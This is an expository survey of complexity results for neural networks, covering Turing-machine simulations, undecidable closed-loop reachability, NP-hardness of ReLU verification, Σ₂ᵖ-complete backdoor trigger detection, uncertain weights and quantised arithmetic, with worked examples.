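*Turing Computability with Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1991) proved that a finite network with ordinary connections can do everything a digital computer can. Its units use a version of ReLU that stops rising at 1. Jordan Pollack had already built a universal network, but its units multiplied their inputs together, and many researchers believed that such products were necessary.

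The proof stores a counter value n as a binary fraction with n ones, so 0, 1, 2 and 3 become 0, 0.1, 0.11 and 0.111. If q is the stored number, q/2 + 1/2 adds one to the counter and 2q − 1 subtracts one. A clipped unit with input 2q outputs 0 if the counter is zero and 1 otherwise. A few units can therefore perform each counter operation, and fewer than 100,000 can simulate a universal Turing machine. This means no algorithm can decide, for every such network, whether a given unit ever outputs 1. The question is decidable if every unit can output only 0 or 1, because the network then has finitely many states.

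This way of storing numbers makes the simulation exponentially slower than the machine, as Siegelmann and Sontag later noted. In *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (1992), they removed the slowdown by storing symbols as base-4 digits, and they needed only 1,058 units. Their 1995 journal version reduced the number to 886, and another construction from that year uses 25.

### A controller that runs a counter program

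Schilling and Zimmermann describe their version of the proof as mainly pedagogical, and it is short enough to check by hand. It translates any two-counter machine into a ReLU controller and a plant (the system under control) that only copies the controller's output into the next state. The state has three coordinates: the current program line number pc and the two counters c₀ and c₁.

The controller has to apply the right instruction at each step, so it needs a way to detect the current line. For each line ℓ, three units compute

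z = ReLU(pc − ℓ + 1), a = ReLU(z − 2·ReLU(z − 1)).

If pc = ℓ, then z = 1 and a = 1. If pc < ℓ, then z = 0 and a = 0. If pc > ℓ, then z ≥ 2, so z − 2(z − 1) = 2 − z ≤ 0 and a = 0. Therefore a = 1 exactly when the program is on line ℓ.

Each line also has a gadget, a small group of units that carries out its instruction. For the instructions on counter 0, the gadgets compute:

| Instruction on line ℓ | New c₀ | New pc |
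|---|---|---|
| INC(0) | c₀ + a | pc + a |
| DEC(0) | ReLU(c₀ − a) | pc + a |
| JZ(0, ℓ′) | c₀ | pc + a + (ℓ′ − ℓ − 1)·t |

Here t = ReLU(ReLU(1 − c₀) + a − 1), which is 1 only if the program is on line ℓ and the counter is zero. In that case the new pc is ℓ + 1 + (ℓ′ − ℓ − 1) = ℓ′, the jump target. (The figure in Schilling and Zimmermann's paper gives the weight as ℓ′ − ℓ − 2, which would lead to the line before ℓ′. Schilling's earlier slides have the correct weight.) When a = 0, all three gadgets return the state unchanged.

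A program with k lines has k − 1 gadgets, one for each line except STOP, and they all run in parallel. When the program is on any line other than STOP, one gadget returns the next state and the other k − 2 return copies of the current state. The last layer adds their outputs and subtracts k − 2 copies of the current state, which leaves only the next state. On the STOP line, all k − 1 gadgets return copies of the current state, so the subtraction leaves one copy and the state no longer changes.

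### Three instructions in numbers

Take a program with three instructions before STOP:

```
0: INC(0)
1: DEC(0)
2: JZ(0, 0)
3: STOP
```

It has four lines, so the last layer subtracts two copies of the current state. Writing states as (pc, c₀, c₁), the network computes:

| Current state | Gadget 0 | Gadget 1 | Gadget 2 | Sum | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
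| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (4, 2, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |
| (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

In the second row, the detector for line 0 has z = 2 and a = ReLU(2 − 2) = 0, so gadget 0 returns a copy. The detector for line 1 has z = 1 and a = 1, so gadget 1 lowers the counter and moves to line 2. In the third row, the counter is zero, so t = 1 and gadget 2 gives a new pc of 2 + 1 + (0 − 2 − 1) = 0.

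The loop has returned to its starting state. Its three states form an invariant set, and none of them is on the STOP line, so the loop is safe if the STOP line is the unsafe set.

Replacing DEC(0) on line 1 with INC(0) changes a single weight in the network from −1 to 1. The states are then (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (2, 2, 0) and (3, 2, 0). At the third step the counter is 2, so t = 0, the program does not jump, and the loop reaches the unsafe set. For programs this short, running the loop shows the effect of the change. But an algorithm that predicted such effects for programs of every length would solve the halting problem.

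### Restrictions that do not help

Reachability is thus undecidable even for controllers with three inputs and outputs, six hidden layers and whole-number weights, starting from a single state. Longer programs require wider layers but not more of them. Reachability remains undecidable even if only simple plants are allowed, as long as they include the plant that copies its input.

Reachability is undecidable even for networks with a single hidden layer. Schilling and Zimmermann place the layers of the original network side by side in one wide layer and connect them so that each passes its results to the next in the following round. Seven rounds of the new network then compute one round of the original. Seven additional coordinates contain a single 1 that moves one place per round, and the unsafe set includes only states in which the 1 is back in first place, which excludes unfinished results.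 However, the number of inputs now grows with the length of the program.

Schilling and three colleagues also proved undecidability for decision-tree controllers, which choose their output by testing conditions such as x ≤ 5, so the difficulty isn't peculiar to neural networks. It arises because the loop can run for any number of steps while its state stores an unlimited amount of information.

For many plants, an algorithm can still eventually detect every unsafe loop. Schilling and Zimmermann prove this for plants that switch between finitely many linear rules, which can describe adaptive cruise control in cars. However, no algorithm can confirm the safety of every safe loop in this class.

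### Tapes inside the unit interval

The counters in this construction can grow without limit, but a real controller's state usually stays within a fixed range. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, show that the problem remains undecidable with a fixed range, using networks of width 4 whose states consist of four numbers between 0 and 1.

The digits of two numbers store a Turing machine's tape, as in the smooth systems described earlier. The encoding here, from Siegelmann and Sontag's 1992 paper, uses base 4, with the digit 1 representing the symbol 0 and the digit 3 representing the symbol 1. The tape 0, 1, 1 becomes 0.133 in base 4, which is 1/4 + 3/16 + 3/64 = 31/64.

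Ordinary binary digits would not work. The expansions 0.0111… and 0.1000… are the same number, so two different tapes would have the same code. The first binary digit also jumps from 0 to 1 at exactly 1/2, and a continuous function cannot jump. In the base-4 code, a number whose first digit is 1 lies between 1/4 and 1/2, and one whose first digit is 3 lies between 3/4 and 1. The gap from 1/2 to 3/4 gives a continuous function room to climb from 1 to 3:

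lead(x) = 1 + 8·ReLU(x − 1/2) − 8·ReLU(x − 3/4).

The formula 4x − lead(x) then removes the first digit. It turns 31/64 into 31/16 − 1 = 15/16, which is 0.33 in base 4. The network computes (x + d)/4 to add a digit d at the front. These operations let it move symbols between the two numbers. The second number also begins with a few digits that record the machine's internal state. A third coordinate is workspace, and width 3 is enough for the whole simulation.

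### Starting states that encode nothing

A safety question usually concerns a region of starting states, such as every position and speed within certain limits. Almost none of the points in such a region are valid codes, since a valid code contains only the digits 1 and 3. The network still updates the other points, and one of them might reach the unsafe set even though the machine never halts. The translation from halting to reachability would then give the wrong answer.

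Bournez and colleagues prove that adding layers at the start cannot turn every input into a valid code unless every input gets the same code. ReLU networks compute only continuous functions, and a continuous function that takes two different values on a region without gaps also takes every value in between. There is a gap between any two valid codes, just as there is between 1/2 and 3/4, so layers that output two different codes would also output the invalid values between them.

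They solve this by detecting invalid inputs as the simulation proceeds. A fourth coordinate, x₄, starts at zero. Before each step, the network computes an error that is zero if the first digits of both stored tapes are 1 or 3 and positive otherwise. It then replaces x₄ with the larger of x₄ and the error, so x₄ never decreases. The unsafe set contains only states with x₄ = 0.

If the left half of the tape has the value 1/3, its base-4 expansion is 0.111…, which is a valid code. Removing the first digit gives 4/3 − 1 = 1/3 again, so no error ever occurs there. If the value is instead 1/8, or 0.02 in base 4, the first digit is invalid. This produces an error of 1/2, so x₄ rises to 1/2 at once and stays at least that high. A trajectory that starts with 1/8 can therefore never reach the unsafe set, whatever the rest of the network does.

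The network checks a digit only when the digit reaches the front, so a starting state may contain an invalid digit that the machine never reads. Replacing all the unread digits with 1s would give a valid tape on which the machine behaves the same way. Therefore, some state in the starting region reaches the unsafe set if and only if the machine halts on some tape.

### How the difficulty depends on the time bound

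Schilling's 2023 slides listed the open question of how hard the problem becomes if the loop runs for a limited number of steps. For the networks of Bournez and colleagues, the answer depends on whether the limit T is written in unary or binary. Unary notation uses T marks and binary uses about log₂ T digits, so a limit of one million takes a million marks in unary but only 20 digits in binary. A program that carries out T steps therefore takes time polynomial in the length of the instance if T is in unary, and exponential if T is in binary.

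| Limit on the number of steps | Reachability for iterated ReLU networks of width 4 |
|---|---|
| T, written in unary | NP-complete |
| T, written in binary | NEXP-complete |
| none | undecidable, but semi-decidable |

When the step limit T is written in unary, a starting state that reaches the unsafe set is a short proof of a yes answer, which anyone can check by running the network for at most T steps. If such a state exists, there is one with a polynomial number of digits. Once we fix which units are on at each step, the network is affine and the remaining conditions are linear inequalities with rational coefficients. If such a system has a solution, it has one with a polynomial number of digits. The difficult part is finding the right pattern of units among exponentially many. The problem is NP-hard because the simulated machine can treat its tape as a proposed solution to any problem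 in NP and halt only if the solution is correct.

The same patterns limit methods that compute reachable sets exactly. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) uses a compact representation of these sets and finds that its size grows in proportion to the total number of unstable units, which may be on or off depending on the starting state. Each additional step can add more unstable units.

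The class NEXP is defined like NP, except that the proofs may be exponentially long and checking them may take exponential time. NEXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, whereas for NP-complete problems this depends on the conjecture that P differs from NP. The additional difficulty comes from limits on the number of steps that are very large but short to write in binary. For example, 2^100 takes only 101 digits, but no computer could run a network for that many steps.

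The unary result is the relevant one for most engineering questions. A controller that updates 50 times a second takes 180,000 steps in an hour. A simulation can easily run that long from any one starting state, and the difficulty is in covering all of them.

With no limit, the problem becomes undecidable even from a single starting state. The simulation without x₄ fits in width 3, so that width is already enough for this result. The fourth coordinate is necessary for the results about whole regions.

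Bournez and colleagues conclude that certification gets harder as the number of steps or layers grows, but not as the width grows. This applies to the worst case. Making a network wider than 4 does not move the problem into a harder complexity class, though it may still slow down a verifier. Verifying a single pass takes polynomial time at width 1 and is NP-complete from width 3 on, while the complexity at width 2 is an open question. With smooth activation functions and a tolerance for small errors, they obtain NP-completeness at width 6.

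### One network for every machine

Reachability is undecidable even when the network's weights and the unsafe set are fixed and only the starting state varies. Schilling and Zimmermann build a different network for each program, whereas Bournez and colleagues apply their construction to a universal Turing machine. This gives a single network that runs the program encoded in the starting state on the input encoded with it.

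No algorithm can decide, for every starting state, whether this network reaches its unsafe set, even if the algorithm is designed with full knowledge of the network's weights. Equivalently, no algorithm can decide which states belong to the network's maximal safe set.

The difficulty lies entirely in the starting states, much as it does for the fluid flow that simulates a universal machine. Many individual starting states are still easy, such as the one that encodes the three-instruction loop above, which is provably safe. An engineer may therefore be able to certify the network if only a particular set of starting states matters, and choosing that set well is part of the task.

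### Neural ODEs

In a neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE), a network gives the state's rate of change instead of the next state. A computer then discretizes the equation, approximating the trajectory in small time steps. Bournez and colleagues extend their results to discretized neural ODEs with five-dimensional states and find the same three levels of difficulty.

The numerical method divides each step into two simple motions. One applies a layer's affine rule and the other applies its activation function, so the method reproduces the network layer by layer. It requires a "leaky" ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero. Using a leaky ReLU adds one unit per layer, which is why the dimension is 5 instead of 4.

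The proof appears to have a gap here. The method works only for reversible layers. A sequence of reversible layers never maps two different states to the same state, but the original network does, for instance when it resets its workspace to zero. Starting from a reversible Turing machine might repair the simulation, but the claim about whole starting regions would need a further argument.

Even with a complete proof, the result would apply to the numbers a solver computes, not to the exact solution of the differential equation. The two can differ considerably because the construction uses time steps of length 1. The equation also changes from one step to the next. Bournez and colleagues leave open whether the exact solution of a continuous, piecewise affine differential equation can simulate a Turing machine. Solutions of polynomial differential equations can, as the previous section noted.

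### Weights that nobody trained

None of these networks was trained. Schilling and Zimmermann derived the weights from a program's instructions, and Siegelmann and Sontag stated in 1991 that they were "ignoring issues of training and practicality". The theorems prove that some choices of weights make a network a general-purpose computer, but they don't establish whether or how often training produces such weights.

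Bournez and colleagues are not entirely consistent about why verifiers have trouble with long time spans. In an appendix on neural ODEs, they attribute the trouble to the problem itself rather than the software. In the main discussion, they are more careful and note that a worst-case analysis does not by itself explain how solvers behave on trained networks. Their theorems support the second statement but not the first.

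The constructions also rely on exact arithmetic. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) makes this point about Siegelmann and Sontag's result, and adds that their networks may run for an unlimited number of steps, whereas deep learning typically uses one step per input. Unlimited steps are a more reasonable assumption for a control loop, which may run for as long as the machine is switched on, but exact arithmetic is still unrealistic. A standard 64-bit floating-point number has 53 bits of precision, enough for about 26 digits in base 4, so each half of the tape would hold only about 26 symbols.

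Errors also grow quickly, because removing a digit multiplies both the stored number and any error in it by 4. An error of 10⁻¹⁵ would exceed 1 after 25 such operations. Bournez and colleagues point out that an approximate network would therefore need to be more precise, and hence larger, the longer it had to run. A single fixed network can simulate a machine forever only if it is exact.

Engineers sometimes constrain a network's weights so that it never increases the distance between two states. They do this, for example, in deep equilibrium models, which apply one block repeatedly until its output settles. A network constrained this way cannot bring the later digits of a tape to the front. Bournez and colleagues believe that reachability within a time limit is no longer NEXP-complete under this constraint, but they have not proved it.

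## One pass through a network: why verification is NP-hard, and what makes it harder

An algorithm can always decide whether a single pass through a ReLU network could produce a bad output, because the network has finitely many units and each is either on or off. But the number of on-off patterns grows exponentially with the number of units, and unless P equals NP, no algorithm is fast on every network. The proof of hardness turns a logical formula into a network that counts how many parts of the formula are true. Small changes to this network show how the problem gets harder when it involves two networks, a hidden trigger or uncertain weights.

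### A proof with two gaps

An instance of neural network verification consists of a network N, linear inequalities that describe the allowed inputs, and linear inequalities that describe the bad outputs. The question is whether some allowed input x gives a bad output N(x). For example, the allowed inputs might be all images in which every pixel is within 0.01 of its value in a photograph of a stop sign, and the bad outputs might be those in which "speed limit" scores at least as high as "stop". Many papers call this the reachability problem for neural networks, although a single pass involves no trajectory.

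In 2017 Guy Katz and four colleagues introduced Reluplex, a verifier for ReLU networks, and stated that the verification problem is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, agreed but found mistakes in both halves of the proof.

Katz and colleagues argued that the problem is in NP because a bad input can serve as a short proof of a yes answer, which anyone can check by running the network on it. However, a short proof must have few digits, and they did not explain why a bad input with few digits must exist whenever any bad input does.

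To show that the problem is NP-hard, they translated logical formulas into networks, with the inputs 0 and 1 standing for false and true. A network also accepts inputs such as 0.5, so the translation needs a component that rejects them. They meant this component to output a number between 0 and a small ε only if its input is within ε of 0 or 1, but it does so for every input between 0 and 1. For example, no truth value of x satisfies "x and not x", but the input 0.5 passes every check in the network, so the translation gives the wrong answer.

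Sälzer and Lange replaced the faulty component in the extended version of their paper, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), with |x − 1/2| − 1/2, which two ReLU units can compute and which is zero only at 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues had meanwhile repaired the hardness proof differently, but did not fix the proof that the problem is in NP.

### Guessing which units are active

Sälzer and Lange use a different short proof, a list of which units are active (those whose total z is at least zero). As with the iterated networks under a step limit, fixing this list leaves only linear inequalities, which linear programming solves in polynomial time.

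Suppose a network has one input x between 0 and 1, two units h₁ = ReLU(2x − 1) and h₂ = ReLU(1 − 3x), and the output y = h₁ + h₂. An output of 0.9 or more is bad. One guess is that h₁ is active and h₂ is not. Then x ≥ 1/2 and y = 2x − 1, so the guess yields a bad input whenever x ≥ 0.95, such as x = 0.95. Another guess is that both units are active, but no input satisfies it, because x would have to be at least 1/2 and at most 1/3.

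The argument also fills the gap in the earlier proof, because a solvable system of this kind always has a solution with polynomially many digits.

Only unstable units add to the number of patterns, since the others need no guess. With 20 unstable units, a computer can try all of the roughly one million patterns, but with 300 there are more patterns than atoms in the observable universe.

A proof of safety must rule out every pattern, and unless NP equals coNP, some safe networks have no short one.

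### A network that counts true clauses

Hardness proofs usually start from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of truth values makes every clause of a formula true. Each clause joins three variables or negated variables with "or". 3-SAT is NP-complete, so verification is NP-hard if a fast procedure can translate each formula into a network and a bad region that the network can reach exactly when the formula can be satisfied.

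Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, gives a translation that is easy to follow by hand. Take this formula with three variables and three clauses:

```
(p or q or r) and (not p or q or not r) and (not p or not q or r)
```

The network has one input for each variable. Its first hidden layer turns each input into two values, one for the variable and one for its negation:

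- value of p = 2·ReLU(p − 1/2) − 2·ReLU(p − 1)
- value of "not p" = 2·ReLU(1/2 − p) − 2·ReLU(−p)

The value of "p" is 0 for p ≤ 1/2, rises to 1 at p = 1 and stays there. The value of "not p" is 1 for p ≤ 0, falls to 0 at p = 1/2 and stays there, so at most one of the two values is positive for any p.

For each clause, the second hidden layer adds the three values to get a sum s and computes ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1), which is s capped at 1. The output is the total over all clauses.

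| Input (p, q, r) | First clause | Second clause | Third clause | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| (0.9, 0.7, 0.9) | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Setting all three variables to true satisfies the formula, and the output is 3. Changing q to false makes "not p or q or not r" false, and the output falls to 2. With every input at 1/2, each variable and its negation have the value 0, so every clause contributes 0.

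Inputs between 0 and 1 broke the 2017 proof. They cause no problem here, because no input gives a higher output than the truth values it rounds to. Rounding sends every coordinate above 1/2 to 1 and every other coordinate to 0. If a clause is false after rounding, its three values were already 0 before rounding, so it contributed nothing. Every other clause contributes at most 1. The output can therefore reach 3 only if some choice of truth values makes all three clauses true.

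If the bad region is all outputs of at least m, the number of clauses, then a bad input exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. For n variables, the network has 4n + 2m + 1 units (19 in the example), so the translation is fast and verification is NP-hard.

The construction also tolerates rounding errors. For an unsatisfiable formula the output never exceeds m − 1, so the bad region could also start at m − 1/2. By contrast, the iterated networks in the previous section needed unlimited precision to store their tapes.

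Sälzer and Lange proved that verification remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, even if the specifications only limit individual inputs and outputs. It also remains NP-hard if every weight and bias is one of three numbers: zero, a fixed positive number and a fixed negative number.

### Narrow networks with a single input

Wurm's network gets wider as the formula grows and needs one input per variable. Bournez and colleagues show that neither is necessary. They store all the truth values in one number, using the base-4 code from the previous section with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false. For two variables, "true, false" becomes 0.13 in base 4, which is 7/16.

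The network checks the clauses one after another. For each clause, it reads the input's base-4 digits from the front and moves each one to the back, so 7/16 (0.13 in base 4) becomes 13/16 (0.31) and then 7/16 again. A second number records which clauses are false. For the clauses "y₁ or not y₂" and "not y₁ or y₂", the input 7/16 gives the output 3/4 because the second clause is false. The input 5/16, which encodes "true, true", gives 0. If 0 is the bad output, some input code produces it exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

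This takes width 3 and a number of layers that grows with the product of variables and clauses. As with the iterated networks, detecting inputs that are not valid codes takes one more unit of width. The detecting component must be extremely accurate, because later layers can magnify an error by a factor exponential in the number of clauses times the number of variables. Verification is therefore NP-complete at width 4 for networks with one input between 0 and 1 and one output. For such networks, the hardness proof at width 3 covers only valid codes, and the complexity for arbitrary inputs is open at widths 2 and 3.

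These single-input networks need very precise inputs, since a code for n variables takes 2n bits. A 32-bit number has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so a computer can try them all. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) used exhaustive testing to establish the right answers for some of their test programs. The hardness of single-input verification therefore depends on exact arithmetic, whereas verifying Wurm's network is hard even when every input is 0 or 1.

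The same distinction appears in additive models, which apply a separate small model to each input and add up the results. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, study the problem of checking whether fixing some of the inputs guarantees the model's prediction, whatever the other inputs are. This check is coNP-hard when the components are ReLU networks and the inputs are real numbers. If each input can take only a few values, the check takes polynomial time, because an algorithm can find the best and worst value for each component separately.

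### What each extra input costs

When a network has few inputs and few layers, an algorithm can list the regions of input space on which the network is affine and solve a linear program for each one. A hidden layer with 100 units divides a two-dimensional input space into at most 5,051 such regions, but with ten inputs the number can reach about 19 trillion. For h hidden layers of n units and d inputs, this method takes about n^(hd) steps, times a polynomial factor.

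A better algorithm would keep d out of the exponent of n. With n = 1,000 and d = 10, 2^d · n² steps is about a billion, while n^d steps is 10³⁰. Complexity theorists call a problem fixed-parameter tractable if it has an algorithm whose running time is some function of d times a fixed power of the instance size.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) proves that verification is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs. A fixed-parameter algorithm for verification would therefore yield one for the clique problem, which is to find k nodes of a graph that are all connected to one another. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most complexity theorists believe none exists.

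The reduction starts from a graph whose nodes have k colours and asks for a clique with one node of each colour. The network has one input per colour, and each node gets its own whole number. Suppose the red nodes are 1 and 2, the blue nodes are 4 and 8, and the only edge joins 2 and 4. The network's output is the sum of three parts:

- a spike of height 1 where the first input is 1 or 2
- a spike of height 1 where the second input is 4 or 8
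- a ridge of height 1 along the line where the two inputs add up to 6, for the edge

The input (2, 4) selects the two connected nodes and gives 3, while (1, 4) selects two unconnected nodes and gives 2. Froese and colleagues choose the numbers so that no two pairs have the same sum. This way, each ridge identifies one edge. With k colours, the maximum is k + k(k − 1)/2 if the clique exists and at least 1 lower if it does not. A larger graph adds units to the network but no inputs, so the number of inputs depends only on k.

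The exponential time hypothesis is the conjecture that 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. If it is true, the result also implies that, for any fixed number of layers, no algorithm can replace the d in the exponent with something that grows more slowly. Listing the regions is then close to the best possible method in the worst case. If the number of layers can grow, verification is NP-hard even with a single input.

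Froese and colleagues point out that high-dimensional data often lie near a surface of much lower dimension, which is one reason to hope that few dimensions would make verification easy. Under the usual conjectures, their theorem rules out a method whose running time grows only moderately with each added dimension. It still allows for easy verification in two or three dimensions, where listing the regions of a shallow network may be feasible.

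The same proof applies to zonotopes, which are shapes formed by adding line segments. Control engineers often use them to represent sets of states. The difficulty of deciding whether one zonotope lies inside another depends on the dimension in the same way.

### Estimating the maximum and the sensitivity

Estimating a network's largest output is no easier than computing it exactly, as Wurm's clause-counting network shows. Let M be its output and add one more unit, g = ReLU(M − (m − 1)). If the formula is unsatisfiable, M never exceeds m − 1, so g is zero everywhere. If the formula is satisfiable, g reaches 1.

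An algorithm that always came within some factor of the maximum, however large, would have to return zero in the first case and a positive number in the second, so it would solve 3-SAT. An algorithm whose absolute error was always below 1/2 would also solve it. Froese and colleagues prove that approximating the maximum within any factor is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer.

A network's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in input that caused it, so a small constant guarantees that small disturbances have small effects. The Lipschitz constant of g is zero exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, so approximating the constant within any factor is also NP-hard. Froese and colleagues prove this for networks with at least two hidden layers and show that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even with one hidden layer.

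A verifier can calculate an upper bound on either quantity, and a low enough bound proves safety. But if P differs from NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can keep its bound within a fixed factor of the true value on every network. Some restricted designs are exceptions. For input-convex networks, whose weights ensure that the output is a convex function of the input, an algorithm can compute the Lipschitz constant in polynomial time if it measures changes by the sum of their absolute values.

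### Comparing networks and finding backdoors

The same unit g can be used to show that several other problems are hard, including network equivalence. Two networks are equivalent if they give the same output on every input, which an engineer may want to check after compressing a network that already has a safety proof. The unit g is equivalent to a network that always outputs zero exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, so deciding equivalence is coNP-complete.

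A network is monotone in an input if raising that input never lowers the output. Regulators impose such requirements in credit scoring and insurance pricing, where a risk score must not fall when a risk factor rises. The network ReLU(g − t) has an additional input t between 0 and 1. If g is zero everywhere, the output is always zero, so the network is monotone in t. If g is positive somewhere, raising t from 0 at that point lowers the output. Checking monotonicity is therefore coNP-complete too, as is checking that an output does not depend on certain secret inputs.

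Like ordinary safety verification, all three questions are about whether a property holds for every input or every pair of inputs. An existing verifier can therefore handle them, and the extra work is in the setup, where an engineer places two networks, or two copies of the same one, side by side and links their inputs.

Detecting a backdoor is harder. A network with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a small patch of pixels that forces a particular classification whatever the rest of the image shows. A verifier must decide whether there is a patch such that the network assigns the target class to every image containing it. "There is" followed by "every" puts the question in Σ₂ᵖ, which is one level above NP and coNP in the polynomial hierarchy. A theorem that Eduardo Sontag proved in 1985 implies that the number of such alternations limits how high in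 this hierarchy a question about a ReLU network can be. Wurm proves that detecting triggers is Σ₂ᵖ-complete when each pixel of the patch comes from a finite list of values.

In the proof, the patch sets some of the formula's variables and the rest of the image sets the others. Take the three-clause formula from before, let the patch set p and r, and let the rest of the image set q. The network gives the target class whenever M is below 2.5, that is, whenever at least one clause is false. A trigger would be a choice of p and r for which no value of q makes all three clauses true. There is none if p and r must be 0 or 1:

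| Patch (p, r) | A value of q that makes all clauses true |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 or 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 |

A verifier can test one candidate patch with one query. For a patch of 20 black-or-white pixels, it could test all of the roughly one million candidates. Larger patches have too many candidates to test. Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which most complexity theorists consider unlikely, no polynomial number of queries is always enough. Detection tools such as Neural Cleanse therefore search for likely patches and can miss some.

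If the patch can contain arbitrary real numbers, the answer for this formula changes. With p = r = 1/2, p, r and their negations all have the value 0, so the clauses reduce to q, q and "not q". The output M is then at most 2 for every q, so the patch is a trigger. The hardness proof therefore fails for real-valued patches, and it is open whether the problem is still Σ₂ᵖ-complete for them.

Wurm suggests this could explain why tools that search over real-valued patches sometimes report triggers that nobody planted. The explanation suits patches with very few possible values per pixel, but ordinary images have 256 levels, and in this example a level next to 1/2 works as well as 1/2.

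### Uncertain weights

In all these questions the weights are known constants. An engineer may also want to know whether small errors in the weights could make a network unsafe, for example on an analog chip, which stores each weight only approximately. The question is then whether some choice of weights within given tolerances and some allowed input together produce a bad output.

This changes the mathematics because the network multiplies one unknown by another. Wurm shows the effect with units that have no activation function. Suppose the input is fixed at 1 and two units output the uncertain weights a and b, each between 1/2 and 2. A third uncertain weight c appears on two connections, so that one unit outputs c and another outputs c·a. If the bad region requires c = b and c·a = 1, then a·b = 1. If it also requires a = 2b, then 2b² = 1. The only solution is b = 1/√2 and a = √2, so the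 network reaches the bad region only at irrational weights. The argument that put ordinary verification in NP relied on short rational solutions, so it does not apply here.

Combining many such conditions can express any system of polynomial equations. Deciding whether such a system has a real solution is the basic problem of the existential theory of the reals. The problems that reduce to it form the class ∃ℝ, which lies between NP and PSPACE. Wurm proves that finding a dangerous combination of weights and inputs is ∃ℝ-complete, even without ReLU units. With exact weights, these ReLU-free networks would be affine functions, which linear programming could verify in polynomial time.

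Reducing the tolerances does not make the worst case easier, since the problem remains ∃ℝ-complete when they shrink polynomially as the network grows. The proof requires weights that are shared by two connections, as in convolutional networks, and the complexity is open if each weight appears only once. Adding random noise to the weights once and then verifying the resulting network is a different problem, because the weights are fixed before verification starts.

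Many verifiers translate a ReLU network into linear constraints with on-off variables. If the weights were also unknown, the problem would contain products of unknowns, which such constraints cannot express. Unless ∃ℝ equals NP, no reformulation of polynomial size can avoid these products. Wurm recommends methods from polynomial optimisation, though these may fail to reach an answer.

This matters more for analog chips than for digital memory. A digital weight has finitely many possible values, so a list of the faulty weights can be part of a short proof, and the search for a dangerous fault is again in NP.

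### Smooth activation functions

Some networks use the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) instead of ReLU. The sigmoid has no on and off states to guess, and it contains an exponential, while Tarski and Seidenberg's algorithm covers only polynomials. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) shows that verification of sigmoid networks is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true. This conjecture concerns the algebraic relations between numbers and their exponentials, and it would imply that an algorithm can decide all statements built from polynomials and the exponential function.

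Ivanov and colleagues also prove, without the conjecture, that verification is decidable for networks with one hidden layer if certain exponentials are rational, including e^b for every bias b in that layer. Because e^b is irrational for every nonzero rational b, a network with ordinary decimal biases satisfies this condition only if those biases are all zero, although the paper describes its assumptions as mild. One could replace each bias with a nearby number that satisfies the condition, such as ln 2 for 0.69, but the theorem would then apply to a slightly different network. They add that the problem is decidable for any number of layers if the verifier may relax every constraint by a small tolerance.

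Wurm notes that verification is ∃ℝ-hard for the usual sigmoid-like activation functions, and that this may be why monotonicity checkers either handle only piecewise linear networks or are incomplete.

### Arithmetic with a limited number of bits

Computers store each number in a fixed number of bits and round after every operation, so a proof about real numbers may not hold for the program. Manino and colleagues give the example of the SoftSign function, x/(1 + |x|), which rises as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, its value is 0.9375 at 15 but about 0.93749994 at 15.00000286. A correct proof that the function is monotone therefore does not hold for the program. They add that rounding differences in whole networks are large enough to invalidate many of verifiers' safety proofs.

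Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) show in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* that verification is still NP-complete under limited precision when linear inequalities describe the inputs and outputs. If the network's weights are already in the computer's format, every input has a limited number of bits, so an input that violates the specification is itself a short proof of the violation. The problem stays NP-hard because networks that evaluate formulas need only simple weights, such as 1/2 and 1, and enough bits to count the clauses.

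The problem becomes harder if specifications can refer to individual bits and the number of bits is part of the instance. As with step limits written in binary, a short instance can specify a very large number of bits, so a bad input may be too long to serve as a short proof. For fixed-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits after the point, an algorithm can still process the bits from right to left, storing only its position and what it carries, as in addition by hand. This takes polynomial memory, and the problem is PSPACE-complete.

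Floating-point numbers, which also have an exponent, complicate verification further. Adding two of them requires shifting one to line up with the other, and the algorithm may have to store exponentially many bits to do this. Alsmann and colleagues prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete for floating-point formats whose exponents have a fixed length. For the general case, they know only that it is PSPACE-hard and in NEXP.

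*Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) proved the PSPACE-hardness and presented it as evidence that quantised networks, which use few bits per number, are harder to verify than networks over the real numbers. The increase in difficulty depends on both specifications that refer to individual bits and a compact way of writing the number of bits. Alsmann and colleagues attribute it to the specifications, but their own theorems show that the same specifications leave the problem NP-complete if the network is already quantised. Most hardware uses between 8 and 64 bits, so an engineer who verifies a network for a particular chip need not worry about PSPACE-hardness.

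### The classes side by side

All the rows are for ReLU networks unless they state otherwise.

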